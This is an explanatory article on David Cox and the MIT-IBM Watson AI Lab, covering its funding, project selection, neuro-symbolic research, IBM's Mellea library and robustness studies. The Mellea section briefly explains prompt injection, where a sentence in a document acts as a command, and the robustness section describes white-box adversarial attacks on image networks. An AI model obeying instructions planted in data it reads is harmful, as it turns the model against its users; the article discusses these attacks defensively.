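# David Cox and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab: how it was run and what it researched

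## How the lab was founded, funded and run

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was a research laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran together from 2017 to 2026. IBM provided the initial funding. Researchers from the two institutions proposed projects in pairs, and the lab's leaders chose among the proposals. The results appeared mostly as academic papers. From 2020, a few other companies also paid to take part. In April 2026, the lab widened its scope to quantum computing and changed its name to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. Its two directors, Aude Oliva for MIT and David Cox for IBM, stayed on.

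Cox earned a bachelor's degree at Harvard and a doctorate at MIT, then spent 11 years back at Harvard, first as a research fellow and later as an associate professor, in work that combined neuroscience and computer science. IBM made him its director of the lab in February 2018. In Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs*, an email interview from that month, he described himself as on leave from Harvard. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT* (2026), he said he made the move because industry was coming to dominate AI, given the resources the research required, and the lab let him join industry without leaving academia altogether. By 2023 he was IBM's vice president for AI models, and he now heads the company's research on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

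### The 2017 agreement

On 7 September 2017 IBM announced that it planned to invest $240 million in the lab over ten years. The announcement, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences carried, named Dario Gil, a vice president at IBM Research, and Anantha Chandrakasan, dean of MIT's School of Engineering, as the lab's chairs. More than 100 scientists, professors and students would work at IBM's research lab in Cambridge and on the neighbouring MIT campus.

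The research had four pillars. The first was "AI algorithms", in which researchers would look for systems that handle more than one specialised task and can learn from limited data. "Physics of AI" covered new materials and devices for AI hardware, and the overlap between quantum computing and machine learning. The third pillar, applications to industry, emphasised health care and cybersecurity, which suited IBM because its Watson Health and Security businesses had their headquarters in the same Kendall Square neighbourhood. The last, "advancing shared prosperity through AI", covered economics, particularly how the gains from AI could reach more people and countries. The lab's scientists would publish their work, and IBM and MIT also wanted MIT faculty and students to start companies based on it.

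The lab later stopped sorting its work by pillar. In the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2021-2022 Annual Report*, the directors presented a map of more than twenty overlapping themes, including efficient AI, trusted AI, causal discovery, robotics, climate and supply chains. Some projects still fitted the old pillars. One on chips that compute by moving protons belongs to the physics of AI, and one on racial bias in US housing credit would have fitted under shared prosperity. A year later, in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2022-2023 Annual Report* (2023), the directors described a pivot towards generative AI and foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Since 2026 the lab has had three areas: AI, algorithms and quantum. Economics no longer has its own area, although the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Who we are* page still lists one person under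 the future of work.

### How a project gets funded

The lab funds joint projects, each of which must be led by two principal investigators, one from MIT and one from IBM. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals* for 2026 set a submission period of 4 May to 15 June. Researchers without a partner could write to Kenney Ng of IBM, the lab's science program manager, for help finding one. Each pair wrote a five-page proposal for one year of research, with technical details, milestones and deliverables, and attached a budget, which the lab expected to be between $150,000 and $300,000. Only people from MIT and IBM could be on the team. The lab promised decisions on 17 August and a start on 1 September.

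Funded teams must give the lab a final report of three to five pages on results, impact and next steps. They must also attend occasional demonstrations and help review other people's proposals. The lab expects to issue two calls for proposals a year.

One year is short for basic research. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Project Proposal* (2025), the form applicants filled in the year before, had the same limit but included a section for renewals, so teams could continue longer work by applying again. Its modest example budget covers two semesters of support for one graduate student, two weeks of summer pay for the professor and a trip to a conference.

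The fullest account of who decides which proposals to fund is in MIT's *Reports to the President* for 2020–21, which describes four stages. Experts from both institutions reviewed each proposal, a steering committee discussed the proposals and gave advice, the lab ranked them, and the chairs made the final awards. The committee was new that year, with Antonio Torralba and Daniel Huttenlocher representing MIT and Lisa Amini and Jeffrey Welser representing IBM. Huttenlocher later joined Chandrakasan as a second MIT chair, so MIT now formally has two chairs and IBM one.

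In its early years, the lab probably funded slightly more than one in four proposals. Cox told Xconomy in *A Glimpse of A.I.'s Future* (2019) that the leaders had approved 49 of the 186 proposals from the first call, about 26 percent. MIT's figures for mid-2021, 125 grants from more than 330 proposals, give a rate of up to 38 percent, which is probably too high. A year earlier, MIT had also reported "more than 330" proposals but only 93 grants, or 28 percent at most. The lab cannot have made 32 more awards without receiving more proposals, so MIT apparently updated the number of grants but not the number of proposals.

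### Testing the $240 million

IBM's pledge averages $24 million a year, but MIT reported far lower spending for the lab, at $6.4 million in fiscal year 2020 and $9.4 million in academic year 2021. Of the 2021 amount, $8.1 million went through the researchers' home departments.

Well under half of the money IBM had promised appeared in MIT's spending, but IBM may have spent much of the rest on its own staff. According to the 2017 announcement, the money would support IBM's scientists as well as MIT's, and IBM's payroll would not normally appear in a university's spending. MIT counted 60 IBM researchers as active in the lab in 2021. Dividing the missing $14.6 million among them gives about $243,000 each, a plausible full cost for an industrial researcher once computing and office space are included. IBM's accounts would be needed to confirm this. Timing may also explain part of the gap, since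 spending was rising quickly, by almost half in one year, and a ten-year pledge need not be paid in equal parts.

However, MIT did not separate IBM's money from that of the other companies that had joined by then, so IBM's own share of the $9.4 million could be smaller than it looks. In those two years the campus side of the lab was spending at a rate that would total less than $100 million over a decade, so the headline $240 million cannot all be research grants to MIT.

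The other companies joined through a membership programme, in which each member pays to join the lab and sponsors projects in it. The first four were Samsung, the medical device maker Boston Scientific, the construction technology firm Nexplore and the financial data provider Refinitiv. In Xconomy's *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says* (2020), Cox said that with members' contributions the lab "could imagine as much as doubling that investment over time", but he declined to give the price of a membership. He wanted a few deeply involved members rather than a large club with a small fee.

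By mid-2021 the programme had seven members, including Wells Fargo, the energy company Woodside and the chemicals maker Evonik, and had raised $30 million, an eighth of what doubling would require. MIT had reported the same total the year before, so the reported total did not grow in the first full year after Cox's remark. The average was a little over $4 million per member, while the insurer Liberty Mutual alone had pledged $25 million over five years to a separate AI collaboration at MIT.

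In return for their money, each member got one to five active research projects, licences to selected intellectual property, help from IBM's software engineers and a way to recruit MIT students. The programme became more active, and the directors counted more than 80 projects that members had helped to fund in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025).

### Counting what came out

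The closing totals for 2017 to 2026, on the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* page, are over 210 projects, over 150 MIT faculty members, over 200 IBM researchers and over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles. The lab also counted 61 patent disclosures, 54 innovations that member companies put to use, and more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers who received funding. (The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Inside the lab* page puts the articles at over 1,600.)

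The total of 1,500 papers by early 2026 is hard to reconcile with earlier counts. In mid-2021, four years after the lab was founded, MIT reported just over 130 papers, 30 of them from the latest year. Reaching 1,500 would have required about 275 papers a year, nine times that pace. Some of the growth is surely real, but more of it probably comes from a change in what was counted. The 2021 figure covers papers that MIT and IBM researchers wrote together. The 2026 figure covers everything the projects "led to", which would include a paper written on lab money by an MIT professor and a student, with no IBM author. The 1,500 is therefore probably a better measure of the research the lab paid for than of the collaboration itself.

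The project totals are also odd. The lab had made 125 grants by mid-2021, so a final count of just over 210 leaves only about 85 for the remaining five years. Either the lab started fewer projects as it aged and renewed more of them, or the 2021 count of "grants" included renewals and the 2026 count of "projects" does not. Budgets may have changed too. In 2021, MIT departments handled $8.1 million for roughly 100 active projects, or about $81,000 each, which is around half the low end of the 2026 range.

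### Who sets the agenda

One worry about company-funded university research is that the company will end up choosing the questions. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that companies now dominate the computing power, data and skilled people that modern AI research depends on, and that this gives them a growing influence over the field's direction. Thompson is also one of the lab's own researchers, listed under the future of work. Industry's dominance was part of why Cox left Harvard, and he told IBM Research in 2026 that it had since "gotten a million times worse".

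There is decent evidence that IBM and member companies steered the lab's research. In 2019 Cox told Xconomy that the lab relied "heavily" on people in IBM's business units in deciding which proposals to fund. He added that he wanted hard problems, not only profits, but people who run a business tend to notice the hard problems in that business. The 2021–22 annual report listed the chance to "drive project direction" around their own data and uses among the benefits for member companies. When the lab turned to foundation models in 2022–23, it changed its call for proposals accordingly, and a year later the directors wrote that a significant portion of the portfolio had fed into IBM's own models and products. However, the whole field was making the same shift, so the timing does not prove that IBM caused it.

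Cox says the lab's ideas start with its researchers. In 2018 he said they "bubble up from the two organizations organically", with the leadership sometimes suggesting a change of focus or scope. He later defended the arrangement to IBM Research, saying that funding academics from a distance does not work and that the company had to put its own scientists on campus, next to the students, and stay for ten years. He recalled an MIT professor who liked the arrangement because IBM drove him towards interesting problems. In his view, the company's influence benefits academics by bringing them questions they would not have met otherwise, and the answers usually turn out to be general.

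The range of projects gives him some support, because it doesn't look like a product plan. By 2021 the grants had gone to 24 departments, labs and centres. Early grants funded work on the opioid crisis and on keeping food fresh. In spring 2020 the lab put out a special call on COVID-19 and funded ten MIT-led projects, including one on how to distribute a vaccine fairly.

MIT MechE's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab seed to signal*, an MIT News article from March 2026, collects the views of five professors who began working with the lab early in their MIT careers. Jacob Andreas, who studies language processing, said that his first lab project "let me launch my lab and start recruiting students", and that it provided computing power he needed just as his field was changing. Yoon Kim called the support "completely transformative". Justin Solomon, who works on geometry, valued IBM's ability to turn messy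 engineering problems into mathematics his group could work on. Faez Ahmed, a mechanical engineer, described the teams as student-driven.

These researchers were pleased with the lab and were quoted in an article promoting it, and Andreas became one of the leads of the lab's AI research the following month. Their statements are still informative, partly because they can also support criticism of the lab. Chuchu Fan, who works on robotics, said that the early projects "largely shaped my own research agenda" and that some of her group's later work would have been impossible without IBM. She meant this as praise, but a critic of corporate influence on academic research could quote the same words.

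Cox has said that IBM influenced the choice of topics. It is harder to tell whether MIT lost research that it would otherwise have done. The failed proposals, 137 in the first round alone, would help answer that, but they would not include ideas that interested nobody at IBM, because every proposal needs an IBM investigator. Giving each side an equal number of committee seats does not correct this, since those ideas never reach the reviewers.

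### The 2026 renaming

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM announced the lab's new name and wider scope on 29 April 2026 in *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*. Each of the three areas has one lead from MIT and one from IBM: Andreas and Ng for AI, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Vasileios Kalantzis for algorithms, and Aram Harrow and Hanhee Paik for quantum. Chandrakasan, now MIT's provost, remains a chair. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, is the chair for IBM, a position Gil once held.

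Quantum computing was already part of the lab's 2017 pillars. Cox told IBM Research that the early quantum projects were few and mostly theoretical, but that everything had since become tangible. He sees quantum computers as useful for certain classes of problem that would take a conventional machine impossibly long, though an ordinary processor is hard to beat for most everyday work. He also expects useful crossovers with AI. The lab hopes for new quantum algorithms in chemistry, materials science and biology. IBM also has a commercial interest in this work, since it aims to deliver a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that keeps working correctly despite errors in its parts, by 2029.

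In the announcement, Chandrakasan spoke of the work to be done "over the next 10 years". IBM and MIT gave no funding figure for that period, whereas in 2017 they had led with the $240 million. They also did not say how much of the original pledge IBM had spent.

The renamed lab's first projects were due to start on 1 September. The next day, *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment* (Hinkel, 2026) profiled three IBM researchers who had worked with the lab while at MIT. One of them, Irene Ko, said she had worked on trustworthy AI with IBM scientists from the first day of her doctorate, "because it was funded by MIT-IBM".

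## Combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning

When Cox joined the lab in February 2018, most progress in AI was coming from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data. He told Xconomy that month that these systems had achieved "truly amazing things" but lacked the understanding of the world that people take for granted. For example, he said that many networks given a picture of a dog seemed to detect the texture of fur and guess that it was probably a dog. Cox wanted systems that also represented which parts a dog has, how the parts fit together and move, and what the animal might do next.

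He also had a practical complaint, telling Xconomy that deep learning needed enormous amounts of carefully labelled data, while many business problems come with small or untidy data sets. In early 2020, in Digital Trends' *Neuro-symbolic A.I. is the future of artificial intelligence*, he called many deep learning products "80-20 solutions" because they got 80 percent of cases right and tended to fail on the rare ones. Perceptive Automata, a self-driving software company he had co-founded, once came across a photograph of a traffic light on fire. A driver who has never seen this can still work out that the light will give no useful signal and that other drivers will be confused, but a network that has seen few or no examples has much less information to use.

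Cox's remedy was to bring back symbolic AI, which works with explicit concepts, rules and logic. It dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s, but people had to write its knowledge in by hand, and a system failed when an entry was missing or wrong. Cox argued in TechTarget's *Neuro-symbolic AI emerges as powerful new approach* that symbolic AI was still waiting, "not for data or compute, but deep learning". A neural network could now produce the symbols from raw images or text, and a logical program could reason with them. This combination is called neuro-symbolic AI, and Cox told Xconomy in 2019 that it offered "a glimpse of something genuinely new".

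### Narrow, broad and general AI

The lab divided AI into three kinds, which its MIT page still describes. Narrow AI does specific tasks, such as playing chess or classifying images, at a superhuman level. Broad AI, the lab's goal, would combine several kinds of data, learn more efficiently and work across many tasks and fields. General AI would be capable of complex reasoning and full autonomy. In his 2020 MIT lecture *Neurosymbolic AI*, Cox added that broad AI should be explainable, and placed general AI at "2050 and beyond".

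The lab was more careful about the date on its own page, where it attributed 2050 to "some scientists" and called it "really little more than guesswork". Forecasts have since moved much earlier. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. "Minimal AGI" is probably a lower bar than the lab's "full autonomy", but the two dates are more than twenty years apart, and the lab was right not to rely on 2050.

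### One question, step by step

Suppose a picture shows four objects and the question is "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" An ordinary neural network takes in the picture and the question together and puts out an answer, with no separate steps for anyone to inspect. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, split the work into three parts. (VQA stands for visual question answering.)

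The first part is a vision network that finds each object and fills in a table of its properties. For this picture the table might be:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Left-right position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | cube | rubber | large | −2.1 |
| 2 | green | cylinder | metal | small | −0.8 |
| 3 | blue | sphere | metal | large | 0.5 |
| 4 | red | cube | metal | small | 1.9 |

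A second network, which never sees the picture, translates the question into a program made of small operations:

`scene → filter_sphere → unique → relate_left → filter_red → filter_cube → count`

The third part is ordinary Python code that runs the program on the table. It loads all four rows, keeps the sphere (object 3), and checks that there is only one. It then collects everything to the left of the sphere, which gives objects 1 and 2. Of these, only object 1 is red, and it is also a cube, so the count is 1. Object 4 is a red cube too, but the code has already excluded it because it is not to the left of the sphere.

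The third part has no learned components, so it adds no errors. If the answer is wrong, a row in the table or a step in the program is wrong, and a person can look for it.

### Near-perfect scores on simple pictures

Yi and colleagues tested their system on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions generated from 90 templates. The system answered 99.8 percent of the questions correctly, against 92.6 percent for people. They trained the vision network on 4,000 labelled pictures. They trained the question network first on 270 questions paired with correct programs, then on the full set of questions, with a reward whenever its program produced the right answer.

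Cox said in his 2020 lecture that the system needed 1 percent of the data that other methods require. This fits one version, which reached 99.8 percent accuracy with 9,000 of roughly 700,000 questions, but each of those questions came with its program. The version with 270 programs used all the questions and answers. The system could therefore be trained with fewer questions or fewer programs, but not with as few of both as the two figures together suggest.

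The lab also oversold the accuracy. Its first-anniversary statement, which RE•WORK published in 2018, described the test as one that had "eluded pure neural network-based approaches". But Yi and colleagues reported that a neural network called MAC scored 98.9 percent without using program labels. MAC got about one question in 90 wrong and the hybrid one in 500, a real improvement on a test that neural networks had already nearly solved. Digital Trends later reported Cox's opinion that it was "next to impossible" for the best neural networks to compare the number of large things with the number of metal spheres, but MAC scored about 99 percent on questions of that type.

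The system did worse on harder tests. In one, the researchers trained it on pictures in which cubes came in four colours and cylinders in four others, then tested it on pictures with the colours swapped. Accuracy fell to 63.9 percent, below several purely neural systems, because the vision network had learned to tell shapes by their colour. This was another case of Cox's dog-fur problem, in the neural half of the hybrid. Accuracy returned to 98.4 percent when the researchers gave the shape detector grey pictures. On questions that people had written in their own words, the system was only about 67 percent accurate.

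*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed most of the labels. The system learned what "red" and "cube" mean from pictures, questions and answers alone, starting with short questions about scenes of up to three objects. It stores each concept as a list of numbers, and calculates the probability that an object is red from how closely the object's colour numbers match those for "red". A filter step then passes on a probability for each object instead of a yes or no. Because probabilities change smoothly, the training process can trace an error in the answer back to the vision network and correct it there.

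With about a tenth of the training pictures, this system scored 98.9 percent, while MAC fell to 67.3 percent. This result is better evidence for the approach than the 2018 one, because the gap is large and the system had no example programs to learn from. But the part that finds objects had been trained on 4,000 pictures with boxes drawn around the objects, and people had written the list of operations. On photographs of real scenes, Mao and colleagues reported accuracy only comparable to that of competing neural systems.

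Cox described this work to Xconomy in 2020 as "a progression where less and less is predefined". He was not an author of either paper or of the video study that followed. Chuang Gan was the only author on any of the three to list the lab as his affiliation. His co-authors were mainly from MIT, Harvard and DeepMind, and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT worked on all three.

### Causes and counterfactuals

Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) moved from pictures to videos in *CLEVRER*. They simulated 20,000 five-second clips of objects sliding and colliding on a table, and generated more than 300,000 questions of four types. Descriptive questions ask what happened, explanatory ones what caused it, and predictive ones what will happen next. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if, for example, one object had not been there.

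Existing neural networks did well on descriptive questions but badly on the other types. A version of MAC with extra information about objects was the best of them on most question types. It got 86.4 percent of descriptive questions right but only 25.1 percent of counterfactual ones, where guessing gets about 10 percent. The researchers then built a hybrid, NS-DR, by adding a fourth part to the earlier design. This part is a neural network that learns how the objects move and predicts their paths, including in counterfactual cases. NS-DR raised the counterfactual score to 42.2 percent and the explanatory score from 22.3 to 79.6 percent.

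Knowable Magazine reported a much higher figure for counterfactual questions, about 74 percent "by one measure of accuracy". That measure scores each multiple-choice option separately, so random guessing would average 50 percent. The 42.2 percent figure is the share of questions for which every option was judged correctly.

Yi and colleagues acknowledged that the system needed labelled objects and example programs, which are hard to get outside a simulation, and that its predictions got worse the further ahead they went. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), a review of the field, credits the CLEVRER test with founding a subfield of physical reasoning.

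The main counter-evidence came from DeepMind a year later. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) introduced Aloe, a neural network with no hand-written logic. One network splits each video frame into objects without using labels. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, then relates every object in every frame to all the others and to the words of the question. During training, the researchers hid some objects and made the network fill them in.

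Aloe beat the hybrids, including DCL, on all four question types. Chen, Mao and colleagues, again including Gan, developed DCL, an improved hybrid, at about the same time as Aloe and presented it in *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021).

| System | Type | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (V+) | neural | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
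| NS-DR | hybrid | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| DCL | hybrid | 90.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 46.5% |
| Aloe | neural | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |

Aloe also weakened the argument about data. It needed no labels except the right answers, and it roughly matched the earlier best scores with 50 to 60 percent of the training data. The same design worked unchanged on two other tests, while NS-DR would have needed new logic for each. On one of them, the causal inference test ACRE, Aloe scored 94 percent, against 67 percent for the best neuro-symbolic system.

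Ding and colleagues kept one idea from the hybrids, which was to divide a scene into objects. When they replaced the separate objects with general image features, the counterfactual score fell from 75.6 to 32.4 percent. Yi and colleagues had also concluded that dividing a scene into objects mattered a great deal, but a network could learn the logic on its own.

### What is left of the case for hybrids

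The remaining arguments for hybrids are mostly that people can inspect and reuse their parts. Cox made this case to Knowable Magazine shortly before Aloe appeared. He said hybrids have "symbolic choke points", where information has to pass through symbols that people can read, and that engineers can build complicated systems by combining the pieces. Ding and colleagues largely agreed, writing that neuro-symbolic models are often easier to interpret and can transfer better to parts of a task. They also warned that Aloe had only worked on synthetic data.

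*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) argues for the approach again, this time for agents. Its case for vision relies on the 2019 Concept Learner, which trained on small scenes and simple questions and then handled more complex ones, while competing models' scores dropped. This is reasonable evidence that the approach can learn from little data, but it doesn't address Aloe's results on causes and counterfactuals.

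Two older objections also still apply. Thomas Serre of Brown University told Knowable that people reason abstractly using biological neural networks, with no apparent symbolic module. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, who co-wrote all three of the lab's papers, worried that the method might not scale, because the symbolic part was still minimal and harder problems would need more of it.

Large language models have since changed the debate, because they write and run programs in general-purpose languages. Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), described moving about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. When a language model writes a program to answer a question and a computer executes it, the work is divided much as it was in the 2018 system. Supporters of neuro-symbolic AI can fairly claim some credit for the idea. But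 language models learned to program from vast amounts of text, without a hand-built set of operations, whereas Cox had hoped for systems that learn from small amounts of data.

### Making language models more like software

In 2019 Cox told Xconomy that some of the lab's bets were starting to pay off, and named neuro-symbolic AI as one of its most promising areas. In his 2026 interview with IBM Research, he looked back on a speculative search across many technologies and said, "Now it's clear which bets paid off," naming only generative AI.

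Cox is not content with how people use language models. Ordinary software has "consistency, encapsulation, abstraction, and formal guarantees", he said, and developers lose these when their program is a prompt in plain English. They also cannot be sure that a prompt will work the same way on another model. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *From Agent Soup to Proper Software Design*, Cox described the outputs of language models as "intrinsically unpredictable and often wrong".

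IBM's answer is Mellea, an open-source library for writing programs that call language models. Generative Computing's *Back to Basics* (2025) gives its developers' reasons for building it. A prompt barely separates instructions from data, so a sentence in a document can act as a command, which is how prompt injection attacks work. *Back to Basics* also says that even the strongest models could not loop through a list a fixed number of times without help. That objection is already out of date, since a model can now write the loop as code and run it, but the problem of mixing instructions with data doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

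Hendrik Strobelt, who leads Mellea with Nathan Fulton, gave IBM Research the example of a developer who wants an email inviting colleagues to the office party. The developer requires the email to be engaging and no longer than 100 words. Mellea sends the request to a language model and checks the draft against both requirements. If the draft fails, the model tries to repair it. In a similar example on Mellea's package page, the program stops after three attempts. The developer then knows that the task has failed, which Fulton considers essential. He argued that a system that works 90 percent of the time is not much use if nobody can tell which 10 percent is wrong.

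The strength of the guarantee depends on the check. According to a copy of Mellea's documentation on planetf1, the chance of meeting the requirements approaches 1 as the number of attempts increases. This is reasonable for the word limit, because ordinary code can count words exactly. If each draft independently has a 70 percent chance of being short enough, at least one of three drafts will be short enough about 97 percent of the time.

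Another language model has to check whether an email is engaging, and it can make mistakes. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* reports that a small model from IBM's Granite family had a balanced accuracy of 51 percent, where 50 is chance, when asked directly whether a text met its requirements. A small add-on trained for this task raised that to 84 percent. A checker with that accuracy is a useful filter, but it falls well short of a formal guarantee. If it wrongly passes 16 percent of bad drafts and wrongly rejects 16 percent of good ones, and 70 percent of drafts are good, about 92 percent of the drafts it accepts will be good. Generating more drafts will not improve that figure.

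Mellea has similarities to neuro-symbolic AI, though Cox did not connect the two in the 2026 interview. In 2020 he called neural networks and symbolic ideas "wonderfully complementary", and *AI transforms how work gets done*, IBM's roadmap for 2026, describes traditional software and generative AI in nearly the same way. However, symbolic code produced the answer in the question-answering systems, whereas in Mellea a neural network usually produces it and code determines whether it is accepted.

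Mellea is closer to another of the lab's early projects, which Fulton worked on. His team wanted a self-driving car to learn without crashing first, so they gave it a small set of rules about which actions were dangerous in which situations. The neural network chose actions, and the rules blocked the dangerous ones.

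## Making models more robust and cheaper to run

Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs are unusual, noisy or deliberately altered. A network that recognises dogs by the texture of their fur, as in Cox's early complaint about deep learning, is not robust because it works only on pictures similar to those it was trained on. The lab's researchers studied robustness first in image recognition and later in language models. They also worked on efficient AI, meaning methods that cut the computation, memory, energy or data a model needs. Cox now argues that small models catch up with large ones so quickly that it makes little sense to pay for the largest.

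### Household objects at odd angles

ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, uses photographs that people had already put online. People tend to share certain kinds of photographs. Chairs, for example, usually stand upright in ordinary rooms, and a network can score well by learning such patterns. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet, a test that removes these patterns. Dan Gutfreund of the lab was one of the paper's eight authors.

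They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph things in their own homes. For each picture, the software picked one of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations at random. The worker's phone showed a box turning into the required position, and the worker turned the object to match. Workers got a description of the object but almost never a picture of one, which might have led them to choose similar-looking examples. Nearly 6,000 people sent in 95,824 photographs. The team kept 50,000, as many as in ImageNet's own test set, covering 313 kinds of object. (Many of the rejects were photographs of screens, from workers who didn't have the object.)

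The researchers then tested six leading networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 kinds of object that the two collections share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a well-known network, named 29 percent of the objects correctly. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95 percent right, although they were asked which objects were in the scene, a slightly different task. The newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap in accuracy hardly narrowed.

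Barbu and colleagues blamed the odd angles and places. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst camera angles. These figures are probably inflated, because the team ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging. Each kind had only about 40 pictures per room, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than ten points between the best and worst rooms.

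The researchers' retraining experiment is better evidence. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the new pictures, although ObjectNet's rules normally forbid training on them. Eight pictures of each kind of object raised accuracy from 29 to 39 percent, and 64 of each raised it only to 50 percent. If the problem had been superficial, such as poor lighting, the network would probably have needed fewer pictures to adapt, though retraining only one layer limits how much it can adapt.

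*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) offers another explanation for the fall. ImageNet networks learned from pictures of single objects, while ObjectNet shows whole scenes, so the networks may have struggled to find the object rather than to recognise it. The paper proposed drawing a box around each object and giving the network only what was inside. This explanation could account for part of the fall but is unlikely to account for all of it, because most ObjectNet objects are near the centre of the picture with nothing in front of them. Under either explanation, a network's ImageNet score is a poor guide to how well it would do in a real home.

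### A model of the visual cortex

Networks also fail on pictures that look normal. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and calculates which changes to the pixels, too small for a person to see, will most increase the network's error. These changes can make an accurate network get almost every picture wrong.

In 2020 Dapello, Marques and colleagues, including Cox, looked to the brain for a way to defend networks against attacks. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* began with 30 existing networks. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the usual kind for images.) The team measured how well each network's activity predicted the responses of 102 neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex, an early stage in how the brain processes images. Networks that predicted these responses better also tended to withstand attacks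 better, with a correlation of 0.85.

The team then replaced the first part of a network with a fixed model of that brain area, which has three stages:

1. A set of filters responds to stripes of particular widths and directions at each point in the picture. The researchers drew the settings from measurements of real neurons, and training does not change them.
2. Half of the units act like the brain's "simple cells", which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. The other half act like "complex cells", which respond to a stripe even if it shifts slightly.
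3. Each unit adds random noise, as neurons do. If its activity is *a*, it puts out *a* + √*a* × *ε*, where *ε* is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1.

The average response to a picture is about 0.32, and the noise at that level is typically √0.32, or 0.57, so a single unit usually carries more noise than signal. The rest of the network, here ResNet50, trains in the normal way and has to learn to work with the noise.

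The researchers compared the result with the plain network and with two existing defences. One, adversarial training, trains a network on pictures altered to fool it. The other trains it on noisy and restyled pictures. "Corrupted" pictures have ordinary faults such as blur, snow or compression.

| Network | Clean pictures | Under attack | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
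| With adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| With noisy and restyled pictures | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| With the visual cortex model | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

Dapello and colleagues reported that the cortex model was 18 points more accurate than the plain network, averaged over attacks and corruptions. Accuracy rose by about 35 points under attack but by only one point on corrupted pictures. The cortex model wasn't the best on any single measure, but it nearly matched adversarial training under attack while losing 4 points on clean pictures instead of 13, and it needed no extra training. The 4-point loss still means about a sixth more mistakes on clean pictures.

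The attacks were also mild. Those that limited the change to each pixel allowed a change of at most 1/255 of the brightness range, a quarter of the limit used in adversarial training. Stronger attacks eventually reduced the cortex model's accuracy to zero.

Most of the protection depended on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 31 points, while accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures rose slightly. Noise can make a defence look stronger than it is by confusing the attacker's calculations, so the researchers averaged ten calculations at each step of an attack to reduce this effect. When they switched the noise off after training, more than half of the gain remained, so the later layers had become more robust. But adding noise to an ordinary network gave less than half of the full improvement, so the brain-like filters mattered too.

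The versions with and without noise predicted the macaque neurons about equally well but differed greatly in their robustness to attack. This complicates the original idea that networks are robust because they resemble the brain. Dapello and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet explain when and why copying biology helps.

### Language models that are confidently wrong

The lab's researchers have worked on detecting language models' errors as well as preventing them. A common check is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree, but this fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) proposed asking other companies' models as well. The lab paid for part of the work, which MIT News reported in March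 2026 in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*.

The method scores how similar two answers are in meaning and calculates three numbers:

- **Self-inconsistency** = 1 − the average similarity among the model's own answers
- **Total uncertainty** = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and the group's
- **Cross-model disagreement** = total uncertainty − self-inconsistency

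Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Its self-inconsistency is 0, so it looks certain. If the other models mostly answer "Canberra", and the average similarity between its answers and theirs is 0.3, its total uncertainty is 0.7, all from disagreement with the group.

Hamidieh and colleagues describe the total as the sum of two kinds of uncertainty. The model's consistency with itself appears in both parts with opposite signs and cancels out, so the total measures only how far the model's answers differ from the group's.

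They tested it on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), including one from IBM's Granite family, and on ten tasks such as trivia, translation and school mathematics. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten answers for each measure, two from each of the five models for the new one and all ten from a single model for the old one. They used a larger model to judge which answers were right.

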